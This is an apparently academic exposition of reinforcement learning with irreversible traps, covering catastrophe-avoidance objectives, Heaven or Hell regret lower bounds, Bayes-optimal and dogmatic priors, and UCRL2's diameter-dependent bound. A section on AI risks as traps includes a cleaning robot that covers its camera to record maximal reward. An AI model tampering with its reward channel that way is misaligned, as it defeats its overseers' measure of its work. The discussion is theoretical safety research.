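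Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this requirement into the objective. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Suppose that the risk at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. Over 1,000 steps the average risk is about 0.65 per cent, and it goes to zero as the run gets longer. But the chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is

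$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\dots\times\frac{1000}{1001}=\frac1{1001}.$$

A vanishing average risk is thus compatible with near-certain catastrophe.

Some risk may be unavoidable, and regret excludes it. Plaut and his co-authors define regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. If the mentor survives with probability 0.90 and the agent with probability 0.88, the regret is only 0.02, although the agent has a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Regret measured against the optimal gain also excludes unavoidable risk. In the earlier example where chance alone decides between a reward of 1 forever and nothing forever, every learner has zero expected regret, although half of them end up with nothing.

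The definition of a safe action stops being useful when every policy risks permanent failure at every step. Consider a machine that earns a reward of 1 per step and breaks down for good with a probability of at least 0.0001 per step, whatever its operator does. It is certain to break down eventually, so the optimal gain is 0 from the start. No action can lower the gain further, so even smashing the machine at the first step counts as safe. A careful operator whose machine lasts 10,000 steps on average has the same gain as a careless one whose machine lasts 100. Their expected total rewards differ by 9,900, but this difference appears only in the bias. For problems of this kind, a finite horizon or a fixed discount factor is more informative than the gain.

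In other cases the danger lasts only until someone removes it. Kosoy studies these in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, also from 2017, where DRL stands for delegative reinforcement learning. States are either safe, dangerous (a catastrophe is impending) or corrupt. Suppose that the catastrophe occurs with probability 0.01 at each step in a dangerous state, that the best policy needs three steps to reach safety, and that the learner then earns 1 per step forever. The optimal gain at the start is $0.99^{3}\approx0.970$. The 3 per cent chance of failure doesn't count as regret, because even the best policy faces it. If the learner wastes one step, the best gain it can still achieve, measured from the same starting point, falls to $0.99^{4}\approx0.961$. Any delay lowers long-run value, so only the best response to the danger counts as safe. Kosoy considers this too much to ask of a human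 advisor and therefore allows a limited loss of long-run value in dangerous states.

### Three meanings of "ergodic"

Researchers often discuss permanent loss in terms of ergodicity, which has at least three technical meanings. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to Markov chains, MDPs and reward processes. A Markov chain is ergodic if every state is reachable from every other and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle. An MDP is ergodic, in the strict sense, if it has a single recurrent class under every policy. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward over one endless run equals the average over many runs at a single moment. The first two meanings concern which states are connected, and the third concerns whether expected reward describes what happens to an individual learner.

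If many copies of the repairable machine all start out running, and their operators always attempt a repair after a breakdown, every machine earns 1 at the first step. In the long run, each machine earns $5/6$ per step, and the average over many machines at a given step soon approaches $5/6$ too. Baumann and colleagues call such a reward process asymptotically ergodic, and they prove that any chain with a single recurrent class and no fixed cycle produces one. But the states don't have to be connected, since the reward process is trivially ergodic in any MDP where all rewards are equal.

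Their opening example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. One trip is worth about 89 points in expectation by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. A robot that always goes through the crowd, however, will almost surely not survive. Its expected total can never exceed

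$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}90\times0.99^{k}=8910$$

points, while the safe route earns 4 points per step without limit and is ahead from about 1,900 steps on. Expected total reward therefore favours the safe route if the run is long enough, and the mistake lies in judging by a single trip. In terms of gain, a trip through the crowd carries a 1 per cent risk of losing 4 points per step forever, so its drop is 0.04.

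If this robot always takes the direct route, its rewards are also asymptotically ergodic, so an ergodic reward process does not rule out ruin. Every robot that does this eventually stops earning, so the average reward over time and the average over many robots both go to zero.

Expected reward is misleading even in the long run when chance decides between lasting success and lasting failure. Suppose a robot has a job that yields a reward of 0.6 per step and can give it up for a gamble. With probability 0.7 the gamble leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and with probability 0.3 it destroys the robot. The expected gain from gambling is 0.7, so gambling is optimal. It is even safe by Kosoy's definition, because it preserves the expected optimal gain. Yet each robot's long-run average is either 1 or 0, never 0.7. An owner with only one robot might sensibly prefer the certain 0.6, but the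 regret of that choice grows by 0.1 at every step.

The discrepancy can grow without limit when gains and losses compound. Baumann and colleagues describe a game in which a player stakes some fraction of their wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent to the stake, and tails takes away 40 per cent. If a player starts with 100 and stakes everything in each round, their expected wealth grows by 5 per cent per round and reaches about 13,150 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so a player who gets 50 of each ends up with about 0.52. Only about one player in seven finishes with more than 100.

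A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each time does much better in a typical run. One head and one tail multiply wealth by $1.125\times0.9=1.0125$, and 50 of each turn 100 into about 186. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms tend not to learn this. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, ended up with less than they started with. Maximising long-run average reward doesn't help either, since it also takes an expectation. The remedies they review have the agent maximise the growth rate of a single run instead.

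### Risks from AI as traps

Kosoy has proposed that several risks from advanced AI systems can be understood as traps. These risks include attacks on the user, corruption of the channels through which the system receives observations and rewards, and harmful self-modification. Self-modification fits awkwardly into an MDP because the learner's algorithm is not part of the environment, so no action can change it. An MDP can still represent a system that has damaged itself by using a state in which its actions no longer have any effect and the reward stays low.

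In the 2017 work, corrupt states are those in which the reward signal and the human advisor stop being reliable. For the proofs in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, Kosoy replaces them with a single state that gives no reward and has no exit. This replacement is essential because a corrupt state might otherwise not count as a trap. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 0.7 per step by cleaning, but can cover its camera and record a reward of 1 per step forever. According to the recorded rewards, the optimal gain is 1, and a robot that keeps cleaning has a regret of 0.3 per step. Covering the camera becomes a trap, with a drop of 0.7, only after someone sets its reward to zero. The formal definition can't identify corruption by itself, so the designer has to specify which states are corrupt in each environment that the learner considers possible.

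Other harms never affect the recorded reward. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy points out that an agent may care about things it doesn't directly observe, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria. Regret can be defined for such hidden rewards, but Kosoy notes that ruling out traps is then no longer enough to make learning possible. Suppose a learner chooses which of two chemicals a factory uses, and one of them poisons a river that nobody monitors. The learner can switch chemicals at any time, and the river recovers as soon as the poisoning stops, so there is no trap. The learner still can't do better than guess, because nothing it observes depends on its choice.

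Harm can be permanent for the victim and still count as a recoverable error. Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors. Suppose a system prescribes a drug to a new patient at each step and receives a reward of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if they die. One patient's death doesn't affect the next patient's chances, so the optimal gain never drops and every prescription is safe by Kosoy's definition. If thirty patients die before the system learns to avoid a dangerous drug, it has lost at most thirty units of reward, and its average loss per step still goes to zero. To make a single death count as a catastrophe, the designer must choose a different objective, such as the product of survival probabilities, or a model in which the first death ends all future reward.

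## Why no learner can guarantee low regret when traps are possible

Some actions may lower the optimal gain, and a learner can find out whether they do only by taking them. No learner can then guarantee sublinear regret, which a problem with a single real decision is enough to show.

### Heaven or Hell

A learner starts in a state with two actions, A and B. One leads to heaven, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to hell, which gives a reward of 0 forever. Action A leads to heaven in world 1 and to hell in world 2, while B does the reverse. The first step gives no reward in either case. The learner knows all of this except which world it is in. The example goes back at least to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls it the "Heaven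 or Hell" problem.

Suppose that the learner takes A with probability $p$. In world 1 it ends up in hell with probability $1-p$ and then misses a reward of 1 at each of the remaining $T-1$ steps. In world 2 the same thing happens with probability $p$. A player who knows the world always collects $T-1$, so the learner's expected regrets against this player are

$$\mathrm{Reg}_1=(1-p)(T-1),\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_2=p\,(T-1).$$

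The learner's expected regrets in the two worlds add up to $T-1$, so at least one of them is $(T-1)/2$ or more. Over 1,001 steps, a learner that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of 500 in each world. One that takes A with probability 0.9 has an expected regret of 100 in world 1 and 900 in world 2.

The proof relies on $p$ being the same in both worlds, which holds because the learner has seen nothing that differs between them before its first action. This is true of any program, even one with unlimited memory and computing power, and what it learns from that action comes too late. A learner that knows the horizon can choose a different $p$ for each $T$, but for every $T$ its regret is still at least $(T-1)/2$ in one of the two worlds, so its regret can't be sublinear in both. No learner is even consistent, in Boone's sense, for this class of two MDPs. With discounted rewards, the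 normalised regrets are $(1-p)\gamma$ and $p\gamma$, and the larger is at least $\gamma/2$, which approaches one half as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it, and concludes from this example that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable. The lower bound also holds for any class that contains both worlds, including the class of all finite MDPs. Kosoy shows that two states are enough by pairing the two-state environment in which action $b$ forfeits all future reward with a copy in which $a$ and $b$ are swapped. Here too, a learner that gets the first action wrong cannot recover.

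The problem gets worse with more actions. Suppose there are $k$ actions and only one leads to heaven. The learner's probabilities for the $k$ actions add up to 1, so its regrets in the $k$ possible worlds add up to $(k-1)(T-1)$. Its regret is therefore at least $(1-1/k)(T-1)$ in at least one world. With 1,000 actions, that bound is 99.9 per cent of the available reward.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes another problem, in which only one of many possible outputs is correct. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it produces that output and nothing otherwise, but it can guess again at the next step. With 1,000 possible outputs, an agent that tries them in order makes at most 999 errors, and so loses at most 999 units of reward, however long the run. Heaven or Hell also requires the agent to discover which of 1,000 options is right, but there the reward lost in doing so grows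 with the horizon.

### Why caution does not help

The learner in Heaven or Hell must take a risk on its first step. To see whether a learner with a safe alternative could do better by postponing the risk, suppose it has two actions, one safe and one unknown. The safe action gives a reward of $1/2$ and leaves the learner where it is. The unknown action leads to a reward of 1 at every step, starting immediately, in the good world, and to a reward of 0 forever in the bad world.

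Suppose the learner takes the safe action for $\tau$ steps and then tries the unknown one. In the good world, an informed player collects $T$ and the learner collects $\tau/2+(T-\tau)$, so the learner's regret is $\tau/2$. In the bad world, an informed player stays with the safe action and collects $T/2$, while the learner collects $\tau/2$, so the learner's regret is $(T-\tau)/2$. The two regrets add up to $T/2$, so the larger is at least $T/4$. For $T=1000$, the regrets are as follows:

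| Safe steps before trying | Regret in the good world | Regret in the bad world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 30 | 15 | 485 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 1,000 (never tries) | 500 | 0 |

A short wait barely reduces the loss in the bad world, and a long one gives up the reward in the good world. Choosing $\tau$ at random does not change the bound. The safe action gives the same reward in both worlds, so $\tau$ has the same distribution in both, and the same equations hold for its average.

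Trying the unknown action only rarely, as a learner does with a doubtful arm in a bandit, does not help either, because here the first failed trial loses half a unit at every remaining step. A learner that tries the action with probability 0.001 at each step has a 63 per cent chance of trying it within 1,000 steps and a 99.995 per cent chance within 10,000.

An optimistic learner tries the unknown action at the first step, because the good world remains plausible until it does. Kosoy notes more generally that algorithms designed for sublinear regret on sufficiently broad classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore in some random or systematic way. The same exploration is what makes them succeed in a bandit.

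If the safe action pays $c$ instead of $1/2$, the regrets are $(1-c)\tau$ in the good world and $c(T-\tau)$ in the bad one. Take a weighted average of the two, with weight $c$ on the first and $1-c$ on the second:

$$c\,(1-c)\,\tau+(1-c)\,c\,(T-\tau)=c(1-c)\,T.$$

The larger of the two regrets is at least this average. The learner can achieve this bound by waiting for $\tau=cT$ steps, or by trying the unknown action at once with probability $1-c$ and never trying it otherwise. With $c=0.9$ the bound is $0.09T$, which is still linear in $T$ but smaller than $T/4$ because the learner can gain little by leaving a safe action that already gives a reward of 0.9.

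### What the proof assumes

Each of these derivations rests on assumptions that a designer might be able to change, and some are easier to give up than others.

The learner gets no informative signal before it acts. Suppose instead that it can look at a sensor before choosing between A and B. Each look takes one step, earns no reward and points to heaven with probability 0.8, independently of the other looks. A learner that looks once and follows the sensor still goes to hell with probability 0.2, so its regret remains linear. If it looks $n$ times and follows the majority, it chooses wrongly with probability at most $e^{-0.18n}$, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent observations. After 77 looks this is less than one in a million. Over a million steps the learner then loses 77 units of reward by looking and less than one unit, in expectation, by choosing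 wrongly. The number of looks it needs grows only like $\log T$, so the problem becomes learnable.

This was possible because looking was safe and the readings depended on where the irreversible action would lead. If the sensor had the same distribution of readings in both worlds, looking would tell the learner nothing about which world it was in, however often it looked. Any amount of experience with the safe action in the previous example would be equally uninformative.

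The argument also requires the losses to last. If the learner left hell after ten steps, its regret would be about ten. For the same reason, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* expects low regret in what it calls passive environments, which the agent's outputs do not influence. For example, an agent that predicts the next digit of a sequence loses one unit when it is wrong, but its error does not change the later digits.

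The same problem arises even when the trap is not permanent. Suppose the learner returns from hell to the starting state with probability $1/T$ at each step, and heaven has an exit too, so that both worlds are communicating. For $T=1000$, a learner that chooses wrongly still spends an average of about 632 of the remaining 999 steps in hell. Its regret is therefore at least 316 in one of the two worlds. The same construction works for any horizon, with a slower exit for a longer horizon, and the regret is always more than $0.3\,T$. So no learner is robust, in Boone's sense, over all communicating MDPs, even those with three states. Consistent learners do exist for this class, because the bound of Jaksch and colleagues makes regret sublinear in each fixed communicating MDP. But the time a learner needs depends on the MDP's diameter, and no single horizon is long enough for every diameter.

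A learner may also know something in advance. If it knows that it is in world 1, it takes A and has no regret. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is indispensable for avoiding traps and that relying on it is a fairly mild assumption, since if people can accomplish a task, someone already has the knowledge it requires. Getting that knowledge into the algorithm is difficult because it is often partly intuitive and hard to write down. Outside help can also supply the knowledge. In Heaven or Hell, the learner can identify its world from one truthful answer by a mentor.

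*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* groups the existing positive results by how they avoid the problem. Some assume that errors are recoverable, some give the learner prior knowledge, and some let it ask for help. The paper's own algorithm is in the third group and asks a mentor. The paper states that it does not refute the impossibility argument and that the algorithm avoids the problem through the mentor's help.

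Finally, regret compares the learner with a player who knows the truth. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers this harsh on a learner that lacked the information to choose correctly, and proposes counting the wrong turn in Heaven or Hell as one error instead of as $T$ lost units. By that count almost any learner succeeds, including one that stays in hell forever. A Bayesian would make a less drastic change and compare the learner only with players who also don't know which world they are in. If both worlds are equally likely, every such player averages $(T-1)/2$, so the learner does no worse than any of them.

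### Acting on a prior

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to the possible worlds and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. Such a policy is called Bayes-optimal. Return to the safe action that pays $c$, and let $p$ now stand for the probability that the unknown action is fatal. If the learner tries the unknown action after $\tau$ safe steps, its expected total is

$$c\,\tau+(1-p)(T-\tau).$$

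This is linear in $\tau$, so the learner does best by trying the unknown action either at once or never. Waiting has no value because the learner finds out nothing about the unknown action by taking the safe one. Trying at once yields $(1-p)T$ and never trying yields $cT$, so the learner should try exactly when $p<1-c$.

A learner that tries at once has regret only in the bad world, where it loses $cT$, so its expected regret is $pcT$. A learner that never tries has regret only in the good world, where it forgoes $(1-c)T$, so its expected regret is $(1-p)(1-c)T$. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smaller of the two:

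$$\min\{\,pc,\;(1-p)(1-c)\,\}\;T .$$

With $c=0.9$ the threshold is $p=0.1$. The table gives the results for 10,000 steps.

| Probability that the action is fatal | Bayes-optimal choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | try at once | 90 |
| 0.05 | try at once | 450 |
| 0.10 | either | 900 |
| 0.20 | never try | 800 |
| 0.50 | never try | 500 |
| 0.90 | never try | 100 |

At $p=0.05$ the learner expects 9,500 units from trying and 9,000 from staying, so it tries. It has no regret in 95 per cent of cases and loses 9,000 units in the other 5 per cent, so its expected regret is 450. At $p=0.2$ trying is worth only 8,000, so the learner stays with the safe action. Its expected regret rises to 800, because there is an 80 per cent chance that trying would have yielded 1,000 units more. Regret counts missed rewards as well as losses from traps, so a learner that avoids all risk of a trap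 can have higher expected regret than one that accepts some.

The expected regret is also the most reward the learner should give up to find out which world it is in. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. It is largest at $p=1-c$, where trying and staying have the same expected reward. There it equals $c(1-c)T$, the lower bound from the argument about caution. This value of $p$ is the least favourable prior for a learner designed to limit its worst-case regret.

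For every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the smallest achievable expected regret is a fixed fraction of $T$. This prior is therefore unlearnable, meaning that no algorithm can bring its expected regret per step to zero as the horizon grows. The learner may still find out the truth, as it does at the first step when $p=0.05$, but not in time to benefit. A prior that includes traps can still be learnable if safe experiments reveal enough about the dangerous actions, as in the version of Heaven or Hell with a sensor.

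Posterior sampling does worse than the Bayes-optimal policy under an unlearnable prior because it doesn't account for the size of the possible loss. At $p=0.2$, it first draws the good world with probability 0.8, in which case it tries the unknown action. Otherwise it takes the safe action for a while, learns nothing from it, and draws again with the same probabilities. After two draws, it has tried the unknown action with probability 0.96. Its expected regret approaches $pcT=0.18T$, more than twice the Bayes-optimal $0.08T$. Even if the action is fatal with probability 0.99, posterior sampling has tried it with probability 0.63 after 100 draws.

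The two methods can also differ when every error is recoverable. Leike describes a set of $n$ bandits with $n+1$ arms each. Arm 1 always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. One of the other arms, different in each bandit, gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. Posterior sampling tries the other arms and loses about $n/2$ units of reward on average before it finds the best one. Over a horizon of $n$ steps, the Bayes-optimal policy always pulls arm 1 and loses $\varepsilon n$. But posterior sampling loses nothing more once it has found the best arm, so its exploration is worthwhile over a long enough run, unlike the search for heaven in the bad world.

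### What Bayes-optimality still offers

Even when the prior is unlearnable, the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under that prior. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this policy as optimal by construction. The paper applies the idea to AIXI, a theoretical agent with a prior over all computable environments, and compares AIXI with the classical solution to the bandit problem, which is also optimal relative to a prior.

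This would mean little if the Bayes-optimal policy could fail where other learners succeed, but it can't fail in that way. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that if any policy's average reward approaches the optimum in every environment of a class, the Bayes-optimal policy's does too. For a finite class and a known horizon, the reason is simple. Let $w_\nu$ be the prior weight of environment $\nu$. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest regret on average over the prior, so for any other learner

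$$w_\nu\,\mathrm{Reg}_\nu(\text{Bayes})\;\le\;\sum_{\mu} w_\mu\,\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(\text{Bayes})\;\le\;\sum_{\mu} w_\mu\,\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(\text{other}).$$

If the other learner's regret is sublinear in every environment, the right-hand side is sublinear and remains so after dividing by $w_\nu$. In an environment with a prior weight of 0.01, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret is at most 100 times the other learner's average regret. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore also has sublinear regret on learnable classes, and it is a sensible compromise on the others.

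Another traditional argument in its favour is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. In Heaven or Hell, raising the probability of A helps in world 1 and hurts in world 2. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, and the property gives no reason to prefer one to another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the same is true in the class of all computable environments. In his version of the proof, Leike takes a policy and a rival that supposedly dominates it, and builds a Heaven or Hell problem that replays events up to a point where the two act differently. If the agent then takes the action that the first policy favours, it receives reward 1 forever. Otherwise it receives 0 forever.

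### Why the Bayes-optimal policy is hard to compute

With one unknown action, comparing $p$ with $1-c$ is enough to find the Bayes-optimal policy. Finding it is NP-hard when the number of states and the number of possible worlds can both grow. 3SAT, which Tsitsiklis used for the unichain condition, shows why. It is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list.

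Given a list of $m$ clauses over $n$ variables, the learner passes through $n$ states, one for each variable, and chooses "true" or "false" in each. There are $m$ equally likely worlds, one for each clause. In the world for a given clause, a choice that satisfies the clause sends the learner straight to heaven, and any other choice moves it on to the next state. If none of its choices satisfies the clause, the learner goes to hell after the last state.

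Until the learner reaches heaven, it has seen only that its earlier choices didn't take it there. A learner that doesn't randomise therefore follows one fixed assignment of truth values, and it reaches heaven in exactly the worlds whose clauses that assignment satisfies. If the assignment satisfies 95 of 100 clauses, the learner has a 95 per cent chance of reaching heaven. For a long enough horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy maximises the number of satisfied clauses, so anyone who could compute it quickly could also solve 3SAT quickly.

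The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether a prior is learnable. A player who knows which world it is in has only one clause to satisfy, so it always reaches heaven. If a single assignment satisfies all the clauses, the learner can match this player in every world, apart from a delay of at most $n$ steps. If no assignment does, the learner goes to hell with probability at least $1/m$, and its expected regret is linear.

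When errors are recoverable, a learner can use posterior sampling, which finds the optimal policy for one MDP at a time and can correct a bad draw later. This is much easier than considering all the possible MDPs together before acting, which the learner has to do when there are traps.

### Priors that forbid exploration forever

The Bayesian learner at $p=0.2$ never tries the unknown action, so its estimate never changes, even if the action is harmless. Leike and Hutter show that experience can also fail to correct AIXI's prior, even though that prior gives some weight to every computable environment. For any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, they construct a prior of this kind under which AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as the expected future reward from $\pi$ stays above a small threshold. They call it a dogmatic prior.

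The construction starts from an ordinary prior, whose predictions they write as $\xi$, and an environment $\nu$ that imitates $\xi$ as long as the agent obeys $\pi$. At the first disobedience, $\nu$ sends the agent to hell. The new prior combines the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.) While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict exactly the same observations and rewards, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The share of $\nu$ stays at

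$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

If values are scaled so that the highest possible value is 1, disobedience earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Obedience has the value that $\xi$ assigns to it. If that value is greater than $\varepsilon$, obeying is the only optimal action. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99 per cent certain that disobedience leads to hell, and it obeys whenever it expects obedience to earn more than 1 per cent of the highest possible value.

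AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior therefore earns almost the same value as $\pi$ in every environment, including those where $\pi$ does badly. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, every policy is uniquely optimal under some prior. So if we know only that a policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, we know nothing about how well it performs.

Prediction doesn't have this weakness. Leike and Hutter note that when a universal predictor forecasts a computable sequence of digits, changing the universal prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. The predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it eventually gets evidence against a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a dogmatic prior keeps it from taking the actions that would prove the prior wrong.

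Leike and Hutter designed their prior to produce this effect, and nobody would choose it deliberately. But the effect doesn't depend on extreme weights. In the example above, a reasonable 20 per cent estimate of danger produced it when the safe action gave a reward of 0.9. The agent isn't necessarily making a mistake, because in some worlds disobedience does lead to hell, and an agent that always obeys can't tell these worlds from the harmless ones. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI, or using optimism, so that the prior doesn't bias the agent forever, but either remedy sends the agent to hell in the worlds where the prior is right.

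## How recoverability enters the proof of a regret bound

An optimistic learner enters a trap whenever it can't rule out higher reward there, yet optimism underlies many of the strongest regret bounds. These bounds hold because their proofs assume a restricted class of MDPs. The proof for UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, uses this restriction in one inequality. Intuitively, a learner that tries a poor action may end up in a bad part of the MDP and need up to $D$ steps on average to get back, where $D$ is the diameter. The error can therefore reduce its total reward by about $D$, so the bound needs $D$ to be finite.

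### How UCRL2 chooses its actions

UCRL2 counts how often it has tried each action $a$ in each state $s$, and records the average reward and the observed frequencies $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ of the next states. From these it defines a set of plausible MDPs. Transition probabilities $\tilde p$ are plausible if, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s'}\big|\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big|\;\le\; d(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}}.$$

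Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ has been tried in state $s$ so far, $t$ is the current step and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. A similar margin applies to the rewards. The margins are wide enough that the true MDP is in the set with high probability.

They are very wide at first. The sum on the left can never exceed 2, so a margin of 2 or more excludes nothing. With 20 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the data at step 1,000,000 exclude no transition probabilities for an action tried fewer than about 1,340 times. After 10,000 tries the margin is still 0.73. For an action the learner has never tried, every reward between 0 and 1 and every next state is plausible.

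The algorithm then looks for the plausible MDP with the highest optimal gain, treating the choice of transition probabilities as part of the action. It computes the highest total reward obtainable in one step, then in two steps, and so on. In each round it moves up to $d(s,a)/2$ of probability from the states with the lowest totals so far to the state with the highest. Once the totals for all states grow at nearly the same rate, that rate is close to the highest plausible gain, and the algorithm follows the policy formed by the maximising actions.

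UCRL2 keeps this policy for a whole episode. An episode ends when the learner has tried some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Episodes are only planning intervals, and the learner doesn't return to a starting state between them. Since each episode ends when the number of tries of some action in some state has doubled, there are at most $SA\log_2(8T/SA)$ episodes in $T$ steps. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is at most about 1,630 episodes in a million steps.

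### The step that needs a way back

Let $\tilde g$, $\tilde h$, $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ be the gain, bias, rewards and transition probabilities of the optimistic MDP the algorithm has chosen. If the true MDP is among the plausible ones, $\tilde g$ is at least the true optimal gain $g^{*}$, apart from a small computational error. The regret at a step is then at most $\tilde g-r(s,a)$, where $r(s,a)$ is the true mean reward. To bound the regret, we must show that this difference shrinks as the data accumulate.

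The Poisson equation for the optimistic MDP splits the excess into three parts:

$$\tilde g-r(s,a)=\underbrace{\tilde r(s,a)-r(s,a)}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{s'}(\tilde p-p)(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde h(s')}_{\text{transition error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde h(s')-\tilde h(s)}_{\text{expected change in bias}}.$$

The reward error is at most twice the margin for rewards. The expected changes in the bias $\tilde h$ mostly cancel over an episode, because a rise at one step offsets a fall at another. This leaves the difference between the bias at the end and at the start of the episode, plus random noise.

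The transition error is the product of a mistake about probabilities and a difference in bias. The learner can estimate probabilities as accurately as it likes by trying the action often enough. But a small mistake about probabilities could still be expensive if one state were worth vastly more than another. The proof therefore needs a limit on the range of $\tilde h$, and this is where it uses recoverability:

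$$\max_s\tilde h(s)-\min_s\tilde h(s)\;\le\; D .$$

Starting from state $x$ can be worth at most $D$ units more than starting from state $y$. In the true MDP, some policy gets from $y$ to $x$ in at most $D$ steps on average. The true MDP is plausible, so the optimistic planner can use the same route. An agent in $y$ could go to $x$ first and then do whatever is best there. It would miss at most one unit of reward per step on the way, or at most $D$ units on average.

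With this limit, the transition error is at most $D/2$ times the sum of the absolute differences between $\tilde p$ and $p$. That sum is at most 2, so the error is at most $D$, even if the learner expects an action to lead to the best state and it leads to the worst. Both $\tilde p$ and $p$ lie within $d(s,a)$ of the observed frequencies, so the error per step is also at most $D\,d(s,a)$, which falls like $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$.

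The remaining step is to sum the $1/\sqrt n$ terms. If the learner spreads $T$ steps evenly over the $SA$ state-action pairs, it tries each pair $T/SA$ times, and the terms add up to about $2\sqrt{T/SA}$ per pair, or $2\sqrt{SAT}$ in total. An uneven spread gives a smaller total. The margin contributes another factor of $\sqrt S$, and multiplying by the diameter $D$ gives regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$. The diameter also multiplies the leftover from each episode, which is why UCRL2 changes its policy so rarely.

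### How much the bound guarantees

The full theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from any starting state and for any $T>1$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le 34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)} .$$

Regret can't exceed $T$ by much in any case, because the learner loses at most one unit per step on average. The bound is therefore informative only when its right-hand side is below $T$. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, this requires $T>D^2S^2A$. For 20 states and 5 actions:

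| Diameter | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ for $T=1{,}000{,}000$ | Steps needed for $DS\sqrt{AT}<T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 450,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 | about 4.5 million | 20 million |
| 1,000 | about 45 million | 2 billion |

When the diameter is 1,000, the agent can recover from every error, but the regret bound is still too large to guarantee anything over a million steps. Until the run is long enough, a large finite diameter gives no better guarantee than an infinite one.

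The constant and the logarithm increase the required number of steps considerably. To guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 per step with 95 per cent probability, the formula that Jaksch and colleagues derive requires about 1.5 trillion steps at a diameter of 10 and about 19,000 trillion at a diameter of 1,000. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, since the proof allows for the worst case at every step. Fruit and colleagues use a version of the bound that replaces one factor of $\sqrt S$ with $\sqrt\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. If $\Gamma=2$, the 2 billion steps in the table fall to 200 million, but the number of steps still grows as $D^2$.

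Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. For any learner, any $S,A\ge10$, any $D\ge20\log_A S$ and any $T\ge DSA$, Jaksch and colleagues construct an MDP with diameter $D$ on which expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

Its building block has two states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. The learner switches between them with probability $\theta=4/D$ at each step, whichever action it takes, except that one special action in the zero-reward state raises the probability of leaving to $\theta+\varepsilon$. There are $S/2$ copies of this block, linked through their zero-reward states, and only one copy contains the special action. The learner has to find that action among roughly $SA/4$ candidates.

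A rough calculation shows where $D$ comes from. Distinguishing a probability of $\theta+\varepsilon$ from $\theta$ takes on the order of $\theta/\varepsilon^2$ tries, so testing all the candidates takes about $SA\theta/4\varepsilon^2$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{SA\theta/4T}$, testing takes about all $T$ steps of the run. During that time the learner earns about $\varepsilon/4\theta$ less per step than it would with the special action. Multiplying by $T$ and substituting $\theta=4/D$ gives a loss of about $\sqrt{DSAT}/16$. When the switches are rare, the learner stays in the good state for longer after each arrival, so a small difference in the chance of getting there affects its reward more.

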